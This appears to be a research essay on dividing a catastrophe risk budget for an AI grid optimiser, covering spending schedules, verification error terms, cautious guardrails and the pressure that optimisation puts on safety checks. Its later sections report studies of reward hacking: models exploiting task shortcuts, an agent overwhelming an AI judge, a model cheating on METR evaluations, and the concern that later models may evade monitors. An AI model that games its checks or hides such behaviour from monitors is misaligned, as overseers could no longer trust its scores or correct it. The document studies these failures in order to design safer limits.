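These schedules all divide bound-failure probability, which here is the chance of ever approving an update whose risk exceeds its limit. Approving such an update is not itself a catastrophe. Tangri and Calliess point out that a false bound may not even lead to a wrong approval, because the update may still fail the test or be within the limit.

Let δ be the chance of ever approving a version above its limit, and hₜ the limit on the chance of catastrophe in year t. The budget has to cover both, because

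P(catastrophe) ≤ δ + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₅.

In the worst case, an unsafe version always causes a catastrophe, so all of δ, the chance that an unsafe version passes the test, counts against the budget. The usual δ of 0.05 is fifty times the grid's whole budget of 10⁻³. If the operator instead sets δ at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and leaves the other 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the yearly limits, a failure-free test needs about 2.5 times as much data, because ln(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 7.6. That is a fairly modest increase in data. It is harder to test against such small yearly limits at all.

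The operator could also apply a spending schedule to the yearly hazards hₜ, and by the union bound the total would stay within budget if each year stayed within its share. But a statistician sets the false-positive rate by choosing a threshold, and that rate is correct whether or not the drug works. The hazard rate depends on the system and its surroundings, so allocating 2 × 10⁻⁴ to year three does not make the hazard that low. The operator can only reduce the hazard, for example by running the system for fewer hours or adding a protective layer, and then estimate what remains. Nobody can observe how much of a year's share the system used.

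Another difference is that a later trial can correct a false positive, but after a catastrophe there may be no later period in which to spend the rest of the risk budget or apply what people learned.

The standard spending functions are also a poor fit for harm. The O'Brien–Fleming curve reflects how random variation shrinks as patients accumulate, and it becomes steeper as the total budget gets smaller. Applied to a budget of 10⁻³ over five years, it would allow 0.3% of the budget in the first two and a half years and 48% in the last six months, and there is no reason for a power grid's risk to follow that pattern.

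### After a safe first year

Suppose the grid gets through its first year without a blackout. The operator planned to use 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the 10⁻³ budget each year, so keeping to the plan leaves 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the remaining four years. The operator could instead argue that the first year's risk came to nothing and reset the budget to the full 10⁻³. The table shows what happens if the operator resets after every safe year and spreads the full amount evenly over the years left.

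| Year | Planned remainder | Reset after every safe year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |

With resets, the total risk is 2.3 × 10⁻³, more than twice the original budget, although the operator never plans to exceed 10⁻³ from any point onwards. Anyone who knew the policy at the start would have known this total, because the resets are almost certain to happen: a system within its budget gets through the first year with probability 99.98%.

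The case for resetting the budget is that decisions can affect only the future, and the first year's risk is over. A new operator with an identical system would receive the full 10⁻³, so it seems unfair to give the experienced operator less. This is a reasonable argument for granting a new budget when the five years end, but it is weaker in the middle of the period. If 10⁻³ was an acceptable risk for five years of service, the same yearly rate allows 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the remaining four, which is the planned remainder.

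An operator could also start a new five-year plan every year and use only a fifth of each plan's risk budget before replacing it. The risk would stay at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year and never exceed 10⁻³ in any five years, but it would reach about 6 × 10⁻³ over thirty. This policy is consistent if the responsible body meant to set a yearly rate, but it does not limit the total. The same is true of nuclear plants that reset their outage count every week.

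A safe year is also a weak reason to reset, because it provides little evidence about the true hazard. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the true hazard is 100 times the planned one, or 2 × 10⁻² a year. Even at that hazard, the system would have a 98% chance of a safe first year, so after a safe year the operator should lower the 10% only to 9.8%.

The rule for reusing error shares does not justify a reset after a safe year either. Testers recover a share when an update passes, because a safe update could not have led to a wrong approval. A safe year is more like refusing an unsafe update, because something bad could have happened even though it didn't, so the share is spent.

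The operator can legitimately carry forward risk that the system never incurred. If the optimiser was switched off for half of the first year, the system used only about 10⁻⁴ of the share, and the rest can go to later years. New evidence about the hazard, such as a better simulation, can also change the estimate of what the operator has spent. An operator who increases later shares when that estimate falls also has to reduce them if the first year turns out to have been more dangerous than planned.

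The same question arises for bound-failure probability when a company withdraws a system and later seeks approval again. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) treats the repeated applications as a single family of tests. If the allowance resets to 5% for each attempt, a system that is never good enough has a 40% chance of being approved at least once in ten independent attempts, so a fixed reset "controls nothing across episodes". Halving the allowance each time gives the strongest guarantee but soon makes approval almost impossible.

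An intermediate method, alpha-investing, uses up part of an error allowance with each test and restores some of it with each approval. It roughly limits the fraction of approvals that are wrong, but not the chance of at least one wrong approval. That is good enough for research findings that others will check, but too weak for catastrophes, because a 5% limit would allow about five unsafe systems in 100 approvals.

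### Early or late?

The yearly shares can also be unequal without exceeding the original total, so the operator can use more of the budget early or late. The cheapest division gives each year a share proportional to the cost of a tenfold reduction in risk that year. If knowledge improves, reducing risk costs more at the start, so the cheapest schedule uses more of the budget early. If the system's capability grows, for example because it gains control over more of the grid, reducing risk costs more later, so the cheapest schedule uses more of the budget late. The table shows both schedules for costs that fall or rise in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1.

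| Year | Early-heavy | Late-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The argument for early-heavy spending assumes that the region needs the service from the first year. If the region can wait, the operator can delay deployment until people understand the system better, and use almost none of the budget in the meantime.

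Knowledge and capability will probably both grow, but nobody knows which will grow faster, so it matters what happens if the operator guesses wrong. If the operator chooses the early-heavy schedule and the system then needs 3 × 10⁻⁴ in each of the last two years, only 2 × 10⁻⁴ is left for both. The operator must either withdraw a system that the region now depends on or exceed the budget. If the operator chooses the late-heavy schedule and the first two years turn out to need 3 × 10⁻⁴ each, the shortfall is the same size, but the operator can start later or with a smaller area. A late catastrophe also destroys fewer years of remaining service than an early one.

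These are good reasons to lean towards late-heavy spending, but a serious weakness is that it allows the most risk when the system is most capable, which may also be when its safety is hardest to assess. Managers may also treat the large final share as a promise, regardless of the evidence by then. A ceiling on yearly risk, like the one nuclear plants place on momentary core damage frequency, would limit the risk taken late.

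The operator does not have to settle the whole schedule at the start. In Lanotte's lifetime guarantee, the governing software may choose each error share as it goes, as long as it fixes the share before seeing the results it applies to and the shares never add up to more than the total. The grid's operator could likewise fix only next year's share of the harm budget and decide at the end of each year how to divide what remains, provided that each year's share counts as spent even if no harm occurs.

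## Can the budget be divided among world model, specification, verifier and deployment shift?

Guaranteed safe AI produces a certificate with one number, p, which is a verified upper limit on the chance that the AI system violates its safety specification in the world model. A catastrophe budget limits the chance of a catastrophe in the real world. That chance can exceed p if any of four events happens:

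- M: the world model understates the chance of a violation, even under the conditions it covers.
- S: a catastrophe happens that the specification does not count as a violation.
- V: the verifier accepts a false limit, because its method is unsound or its code has a bug.
- D: the system operates outside the conditions that the world model covers.

Let C be a catastrophe during the budget's period. Either C happens without any of the four events or it happens together with at least one:

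P(C) = P(C and none of M, S, V, D) + P(C and at least one of M, S, V, D).

If none of the four happens, the specification counts the catastrophe as a violation, the system was operating under modelled conditions, the model does not understate the chance of the violation, and the verifier's limit is correct. The first term is therefore at most p. By the union bound, the second is at most the sum of the chances of the four events, so

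P(C) ≤ p + P(M) + P(S) + P(V) + P(D).

If the verifier proves that a violation is impossible in the model, p is zero and the bound consists entirely of the four error terms.

The union bound holds even if the errors are related, and they probably are. Engineers who forget ice storms when they build the model may forget them again when they list the conditions a monitor should watch for.

The bound would not hold if an error belonged to none of the four. For example, the operator might install a slightly different version of the system from the one the verifier checked. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann notes that people who rely on a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Both cases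 fall under D if the modelled conditions include "this version, on hardware that behaves as specified".

### Ten to the minus nine, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error

The bound treats every error as if it always caused a catastrophe. A tighter version replaces P(M) with P(M) × P(C given M) and does the same for the other terms. Ord and colleagues use the same reasoning in a formula that adds the risk from a flawed argument to the calculated risk. If the verified figure is 10⁻⁹ and there is a 10⁻³ chance of a flaw somewhere in the analysis, the total risk is about 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × P(C given a flaw).

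| Chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Certain | 1 × 10⁻³ |

In the third row, a proof of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁹ would raise the total by only 1%, so the effort of improving the proof a thousandfold would be better spent finding flaws or making them less dangerous. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. With any realistic chance of a flaw, the total is practically the same for 10⁻⁴⁰ as for 10⁻⁹.

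Ord and colleagues consider a 10⁻³ chance of a mistake per simple calculation reasonable, citing several kinds of evidence. A statistical model of biomedical papers suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. None of this evidence is directly about computer-checked proofs, which probably contain fewer arithmetic errors.

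Their closest parallel to a safety certificate is the risk assessment for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. Physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth through a hypothetical form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 10⁻⁴ per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. It did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies. Nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected limit was 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw does not seem to have hidden a real danger. Most flaws may be like this, but the fraction is hard to estimate.

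A budget limits the fraction of flaws that may lead to a catastrophe. If the share for errors is 10⁻⁴ and the chance of a flaw is 10⁻³, that fraction can be at most 1 in 10. Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. With an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 10⁻⁴ chance of a flaw, at most 0.15% of flaws could lead to the destruction of the Earth. They thought it would be overly bold to claim that the fraction was this low without a substantive argument.

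One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil destroys the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that the reported 10⁻⁹ is right, a 10% chance that the right figure is 10⁻⁶ brings the estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

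A second argument that supports the same conclusion by a different route can reduce the chance of a flaw. The collider's safety analysis contained three arguments about black holes. The first was that they would decay at once. The second was that, if they did not, they could not lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. The third was that, if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would still limit how fast a black hole could grow. Similarly, the operator of an AI system could combine a proof about its software with a physical protection device. The chance that both fail is lower than the chance that the proof fails, but multiplying the two chances would again assume that the failures are independent.

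### Evidence for each term

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into adequate theory, adequate model and correct calculation. Here, errors in theory and model belong to M, and errors in calculation belong to V. Ord and colleagues didn't need separate terms for S and D, perhaps because everyone already agreed on what destroying the Earth means and what the collider would do.

| Term | Evidence that could support a number | State of the method |
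|---|---|---|
| Verifier (V) | A short proof checker; a second checker by another team; trials with false proofs | Good practice exists, but no accepted way to turn it into a probability |
| Deployment shift (D) | Monitors for departures from the modelled conditions; tests of the backup | Usable for conditions that engineers can list and measure |
| World model (M) | Predictions compared with outcomes | Usable for frequent events |
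| Specification (S) | Independent review; comparison with past accidents | No accepted method |

The verifier term is probably the easiest to make small. Finding a proof may take an enormous search by untrusted software, including AI, but checking it is much simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, and people need to trust only those lines. A team could feed the checker 30,000 deliberately false proofs and, if it rejects all of them, claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ for false proofs of that kind. A second checker, written separately, would catch some of the remaining bugs. But short code can still contain bugs. According to Ord and colleagues, a simple search routine in Java's standard library had one for nine years that appeared only with very large lists.

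Full proofs may be out of reach for a neural network that controls a power grid. Ammann proposes using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. A Lyapunov function, for example, is a quantity that falls whenever the system moves, so the system must eventually settle. One neural network can learn such a function for another, and a small checker confirms that it falls everywhere. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a search through possible situations comes with a bound on how much it has missed. Ordinary testing and automated attacks rank lower.

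For deployment shift, D has to mean that the system leaves its modelled conditions *and* does not reach a safe state in time. Over five years, a system will almost certainly leave those conditions at some point, so counting every departure would put P(D) close to 1 and make the bound useless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup to take over, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car.

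Suppose a system leaves its modelled conditions ten times in five years, and this term's share of the budget is 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, every unhandled departure causes a catastrophe, so the monitor and backup together may fail on only 1 departure in 100,000. This is the strictest level that IEC 61508 allows a designer to claim, and testing it would take about 300,000 simulated departures without a failure. The monitor also has to recognise a departure, which is difficult if nobody thought of the condition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to the cars. The old safety record could then stop applying while every sensor was working normally.

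Engineers can test a world model's predictions of common events. If a grid model predicts 40 overloaded lines each winter and there are 90, the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check for risk models that also predict smaller, more frequent disasters. A model that gets the common events right may still be wrong about rare ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts who knew the stakes, and the underlying theory was sound. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that contributed most of the energy.

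The specification term is the hardest to estimate. For the grid, a formal definition of a week-long blackout might count consecutive hours without power. A two-week blackout in which power returned for one hour each day would not meet that definition. Reviewers can find such gaps, but there is no standard way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the gaps they miss. Two teams could review the specification separately and compare lists. If one finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of 25 gaps, two of which neither team found. If the teams tend to miss the same gaps, the true number is higher, and even an accurate count would not show how dangerous the missed gaps are.

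Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving. In budget terms, the verifier term V will probably shrink much faster than the specification term S and the world-model term M, and most of the allowance for errors should go to S and M.

### Replacing the world-model share with a cautious estimate

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) handles doubt about the world model without giving it a separate share of the budget. Its system gives each theory of how the world works a prior weight, then shifts weight towards theories that predict the data well. Before each action, the system estimates the harm using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A separate guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

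They compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If all the members are equally credible, the only safe estimate of the risk is the highest one any of them gives.

In the main result, the system ranks the theories by current weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let P* be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is below δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped. The highest harm estimate among the kept theories is then always at least as high as the true chance of harm.

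The proof resembles the argument for betting tests, in which a tester who makes fair bets is unlikely ever to win much. Here, the true theory's weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its initial value.

Suppose the grid's operator has three theories, which began with equal weights of 1/3, and is considering one schedule.

| Theory | Current weight | Chance that the schedule causes a blackout |
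|---|---|---|
| Lines fail independently | 0.90 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Heat makes neighbouring lines fail together | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ |
| A hidden relay fault links distant lines | 0.01 | 10⁻² |

The limit on harm becomes more pessimistic as the operator demands more certainty that it holds. With δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0167, so the operator can set it at 0.016 and drop the relay theory, which gives a harm estimate of 10⁻⁴. With δ = 1%, α must be below 0.0033, so the relay theory stays and the estimate rises to 10⁻².

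The method replaces M with a higher harm estimate and a share of δ, which covers the whole deployment, so the operator does not have to spread it over time. It can also absorb part of D if the true theory describes how conditions change, because the result does not assume that they stay the same. Doubt about what the specification means can be treated as another set of theories. The remaining risk is that the true theory is not on the list. The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero, and no list of theories about a real power grid is likely to contain an exactly correct one. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, but leave this as an open problem. They also have no method yet for correcting errors in the neural networks that would estimate the weights, so some of V remains too.

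They prove a simpler result for data that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, with no δ. But the result does not give the amount of data needed, so an operator can't tell when the guarantee begins to hold.

The harm estimate also covers only one action. Keeping the total risk of the grid optimiser's 525,600 instructions to 5 × 10⁻⁴ would require a limit of about 10⁻⁹ on each. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten options on each of up to 25 turns, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed frequent explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per turn, because a 10% risk on every turn adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 turns.

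The guardrails that had to learn the theory depended heavily on α. When α was close to zero, they blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, they rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. A real deployment would have far more possible theories than the 1,024 in this game, and a prior spread over more theories forces α closer to zero.

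### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work on complete sets of rules, which the real world rarely provides. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting state of the system, which would be very difficult to obtain.

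Biology is an especially hard case. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, with a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that modelling biology well enough for this kind of proof would take something like a thousand years of progress. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

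Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the general objection in three ways.

Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. This is right, but the guarantee may then be too weak for the budget. They suggest, for example, modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every one. If the set for the grid's control room includes ignoring every alarm, then in effect the control room does nothing to lower the verified risk.

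The second reply is that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But the system may predict well using a model that no person can read or audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The system also needs to find only one way for its plan to succeed, so its model may not cover every route to failure, as a safety model must. And the reply does not apply to ordinary accidents, such as a dispatch program overloading a line.

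Finally, they say that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Of the three arguments, I find this the most convincing reason to build world models, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But it gives no reason to believe any particular assumption is true with probability 0.9999.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. Dickson's objection is strongest against exact models, while a cautious model only has to include the truth among the possibilities it allows. But a model wide enough to do that may be too wide for any useful system to pass verification. A login system or a chip that works only in certain places,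 both early targets for Dalrymple and colleagues, could probably still pass, but a chatbot that must never give harmful advice probably could not. A power grid is somewhere in between, since engineers know the equations for power flow but not what an attacker will do.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an earlier version of the programme's page, ARIA described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and promised quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

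The aims changed before the programme published its new plan in May 2026. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, says they changed because AI was advancing faster than the programme had expected and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme cancelled its £18 million machine-learning area and moved the money to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs.

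The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme dropped a planned second funding round for physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion. A newer call, open until 1 July 2026, sought teams to verify security-critical components and teams to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Neither the 2026 plan nor the current programme page sets a numerical limit on the risk of a verified system, comparable to aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or a target for the chance that a world model or specification is wrong. The plan says that a specification could be an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and it treats the acceptable level as a question for the people affected. That is reasonable for a programme that builds tools, but it means that no team has to show a total for p and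 the four error terms.

The modelling objection is also weakest in cybersecurity, because people designed software and its rules. Ammann cites an earlier US military programme in which a verified operating-system kernel and other components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. More results of this kind would support small values for V. They would provide much less evidence about M for a power grid, although energy dispatch is still on the current programme's list of possible applications.

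## Does the division hold when the AI system itself is searching for the best plan?

Every method so far assumes that failures do not depend on the estimated limits. A valve, for example, does not stick more often because an engineer has underestimated how often it sticks. An AI system that searches for the best plan within estimated limits breaks this assumption. The grid's optimiser looks for the cheapest schedule whose estimated blackout risk is within its share of the risk budget, and running power lines close to their limits is usually cheaper. A dangerous schedule that looks safe will therefore usually cost less than the truly safe ones, and a thorough search will find it.

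The union bound still holds for the chosen plan, but if a team measured the probabilities in the sum on typical plans, those probabilities do not describe the plan that the system runs. Iterative risk allocation also moves risk to where taking it improves the plan, but only risk that the planner has counted.

### One plan out of a thousand

Suppose the optimiser can choose among 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 are harmless. The other 100 each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and earn more than any harmless plan. A check passes every harmless plan and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each dangerous one.

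On average, about 901 plans pass the check, and one of them is dangerous. A plan picked at random from those has a risk of about 0.1/901, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. But the optimiser picks the plan with the highest reward, which is dangerous whenever at least one dangerous plan has passed. That happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so the risk is 0.63 × 0.1, or 6.3 × 10⁻². This is about 570 times higher than for the random pick, with the same plans and the same check.

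| Plans (a tenth are dangerous) | Check misses | Risk of a random passing plan | Risk of the best-rewarded passing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻² |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A team that tested random plans would see no change in its results as the search grew from 100 plans to 10,000. The check would have to be about a thousand times better to bring the best-rewarded plan down to the 10⁻⁴ measured in such a test.

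The example assumes that the dangerous plans earn more reward than the harmless ones. If they earned less, the optimiser would never pick them. It also assumes that the check misses each dangerous plan independently. If the check instead had a 1% chance of missing all 100 dangerous plans together, the best-rewarded plan would have a risk of only 10⁻³. Shared blind spots therefore reduce the risk from a single search, even though they weaken redundant layers. Over a long deployment this benefit shrinks, because every later search would find the same blind spot and the total risk would climb towards 1%.

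### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision analysts call a milder form of this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the top option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

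Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true risk of 10⁻⁶, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The lowest of three estimates is typically about seven times too low, and the lowest of all 1,000 is about 1,700 times too low. The plan that looks safest therefore has an estimated risk of around 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what the analyst believed beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. If true risks vary between plans as much as the errors do, an estimate of 10⁻⁹ among plans that average 10⁻⁶ should move halfway on a log scale, to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some simulated figures but still found that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The adjustment works only if the analyst knows how large the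 errors are, and nobody knows this for a rare catastrophe.

Goodhart's law is the broader observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, lists four ways this happens. The optimizer's curse is an example of the first, called regressional. In the extremal kind, strong optimisation leads to unusual situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the causal kind, raising the measure does nothing to advance the goal, and in the adversarial kind, someone games the measure. For the grid, the extremal kind may be the most serious, because engineers fit risk models to schedules operators have run, while a search can propose schedules nobody has tried.

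How bad this gets depends on how often the measure has very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors follow a normal distribution, strong selection on the measure gradually becomes useless. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, strong selection can become harmful. Even with a measure that has a 0.99 correlation to the goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can then be harmful, and picking the best of 1,000 plans selects the top 0.1%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal and finds that the type of effect stays the same when large errors are rare.

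### An adversary is not a random failure

Security analysts had a similar dispute about terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security set priorities by multiplying the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage (consequence). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argues that these factors are correlated and that analysts should model how attackers adapt instead of assigning probabilities to their actions. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also concludes that the factors depend on each other, because an intelligent adversary looks for places where vulnerability and consequences are both high.

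Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one of them, which saves 900,000 of those lives if that attack succeeds, or lightly against both, which saves 800,000 whichever attack succeeds. An analyst who predicts the attacker's best choice from these figures would protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting against both saves 576,000.

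They advise choosing the defence that does best under the worst set of probabilities the attacker might act on. Brown and Cox (2011) report in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one of the analysts they criticised replied that they had only repackaged limitations his own group had already identified.

Like the attacker, the grid's optimiser chooses after learning which plans pass, while the defender's estimate describes the situation before that choice. The optimiser is not hostile, and the 1,000-plan example does not require it to aim for a catastrophe.

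### Evidence from trained systems

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests almost the same situation with a simulated robot arm. A model proposes several short movements, a checking program predicts the result of each and scores it for progress and safety, and the arm carries out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately put errors into the checking program, for example by misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres.

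With an accurate checking program, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With a faulty one, the share fell only to 9.1% on average, and more search did harm on some tasks. In one task, chosen because it showed the effect clearly, violations rose from 40% of episodes with 5 candidates to 80% with 50.

Khattar and colleagues then let the arm choose only among movements that the faulty program predicted to be safe, so every unsafe choice was one the program had missed. Unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. In the 1,000-plan example, the same increase in candidates would raise the risk almost fifteenfold. The rise here was smaller, probably because 75 movements proposed by one model in one situation resemble each other.

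Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. According to Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), it can come from training a model, selecting among its outputs or revising its instructions. The optimising process does not need to understand the flaw; it only has to keep whatever scores well. In one case, revised instructions raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system got no better at identifying defects. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent in training learned to write answers that overwhelmed an AI judge into accepting them, until the researchers added another check.

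Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks with shortcuts available, and the models exploited them in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Two models with the same base had rates of 0.6% and 13.9%, and the one with the higher rate had been through much more reinforcement learning. Closing off the shortcuts cut exploits by 88% without making the models less successful at the tasks. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones, so a test on easy tasks can understate how often a model will cheat.

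*OWE-Bench* (2026) found exploit attempts in only 38 of 2,912 long engineering trials. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. None of these rates can serve as the check's miss rate in a budget. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues, they depend on the task and the software around the model and should not be pooled.

Exploitation can also spoil the measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

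| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to evade detection. A developer who removes every exploit the monitors catch is also selecting for exploits the monitors miss.

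### Limits that survive a search

Some limits hold whichever plan the system picks, such as a bound that covers every plan at once. Suppose the operator draws M random scenarios of weather and demand, and allows only plans that cause no blackout in any of them. A plan with a risk above p passes all M with probability at most (1 − p)ᴹ. By the union bound, the chance that any of K such plans passes is at most K(1 − p)ᴹ. Keeping this below 5% takes about ln(20K)/p scenarios.

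With a limit of 10⁻⁴, a single plan needs 30,000 scenarios and 1,000 plans need 99,000. A grid with 100 power stations that can each run at ten levels has 10¹⁰⁰ possible schedules, but covering them all takes only 2.3 million scenarios, because the number of scenarios grows with the logarithm of the number of plans. The optimiser can then search freely among the plans that pass. However, the bound covers only the conditions that the simulator includes. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) proves a bound of this type for all the actions a system selects, and another on the risk given everything that system knew.

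The operator can also limit the risk of the worst plan instead of the average risk. Suppose relays that protect the lines prevent 999 in 1,000 catastrophes under every possible schedule. The risk of each dangerous plan then falls from 10% to 10⁻⁴, whichever one the optimiser picks. To support this claim, engineers have to test the relays against the worst schedules that a determined search can find. The 500 staged emergencies suggested earlier for the backup controller would not be enough if they used ordinary bad schedules.

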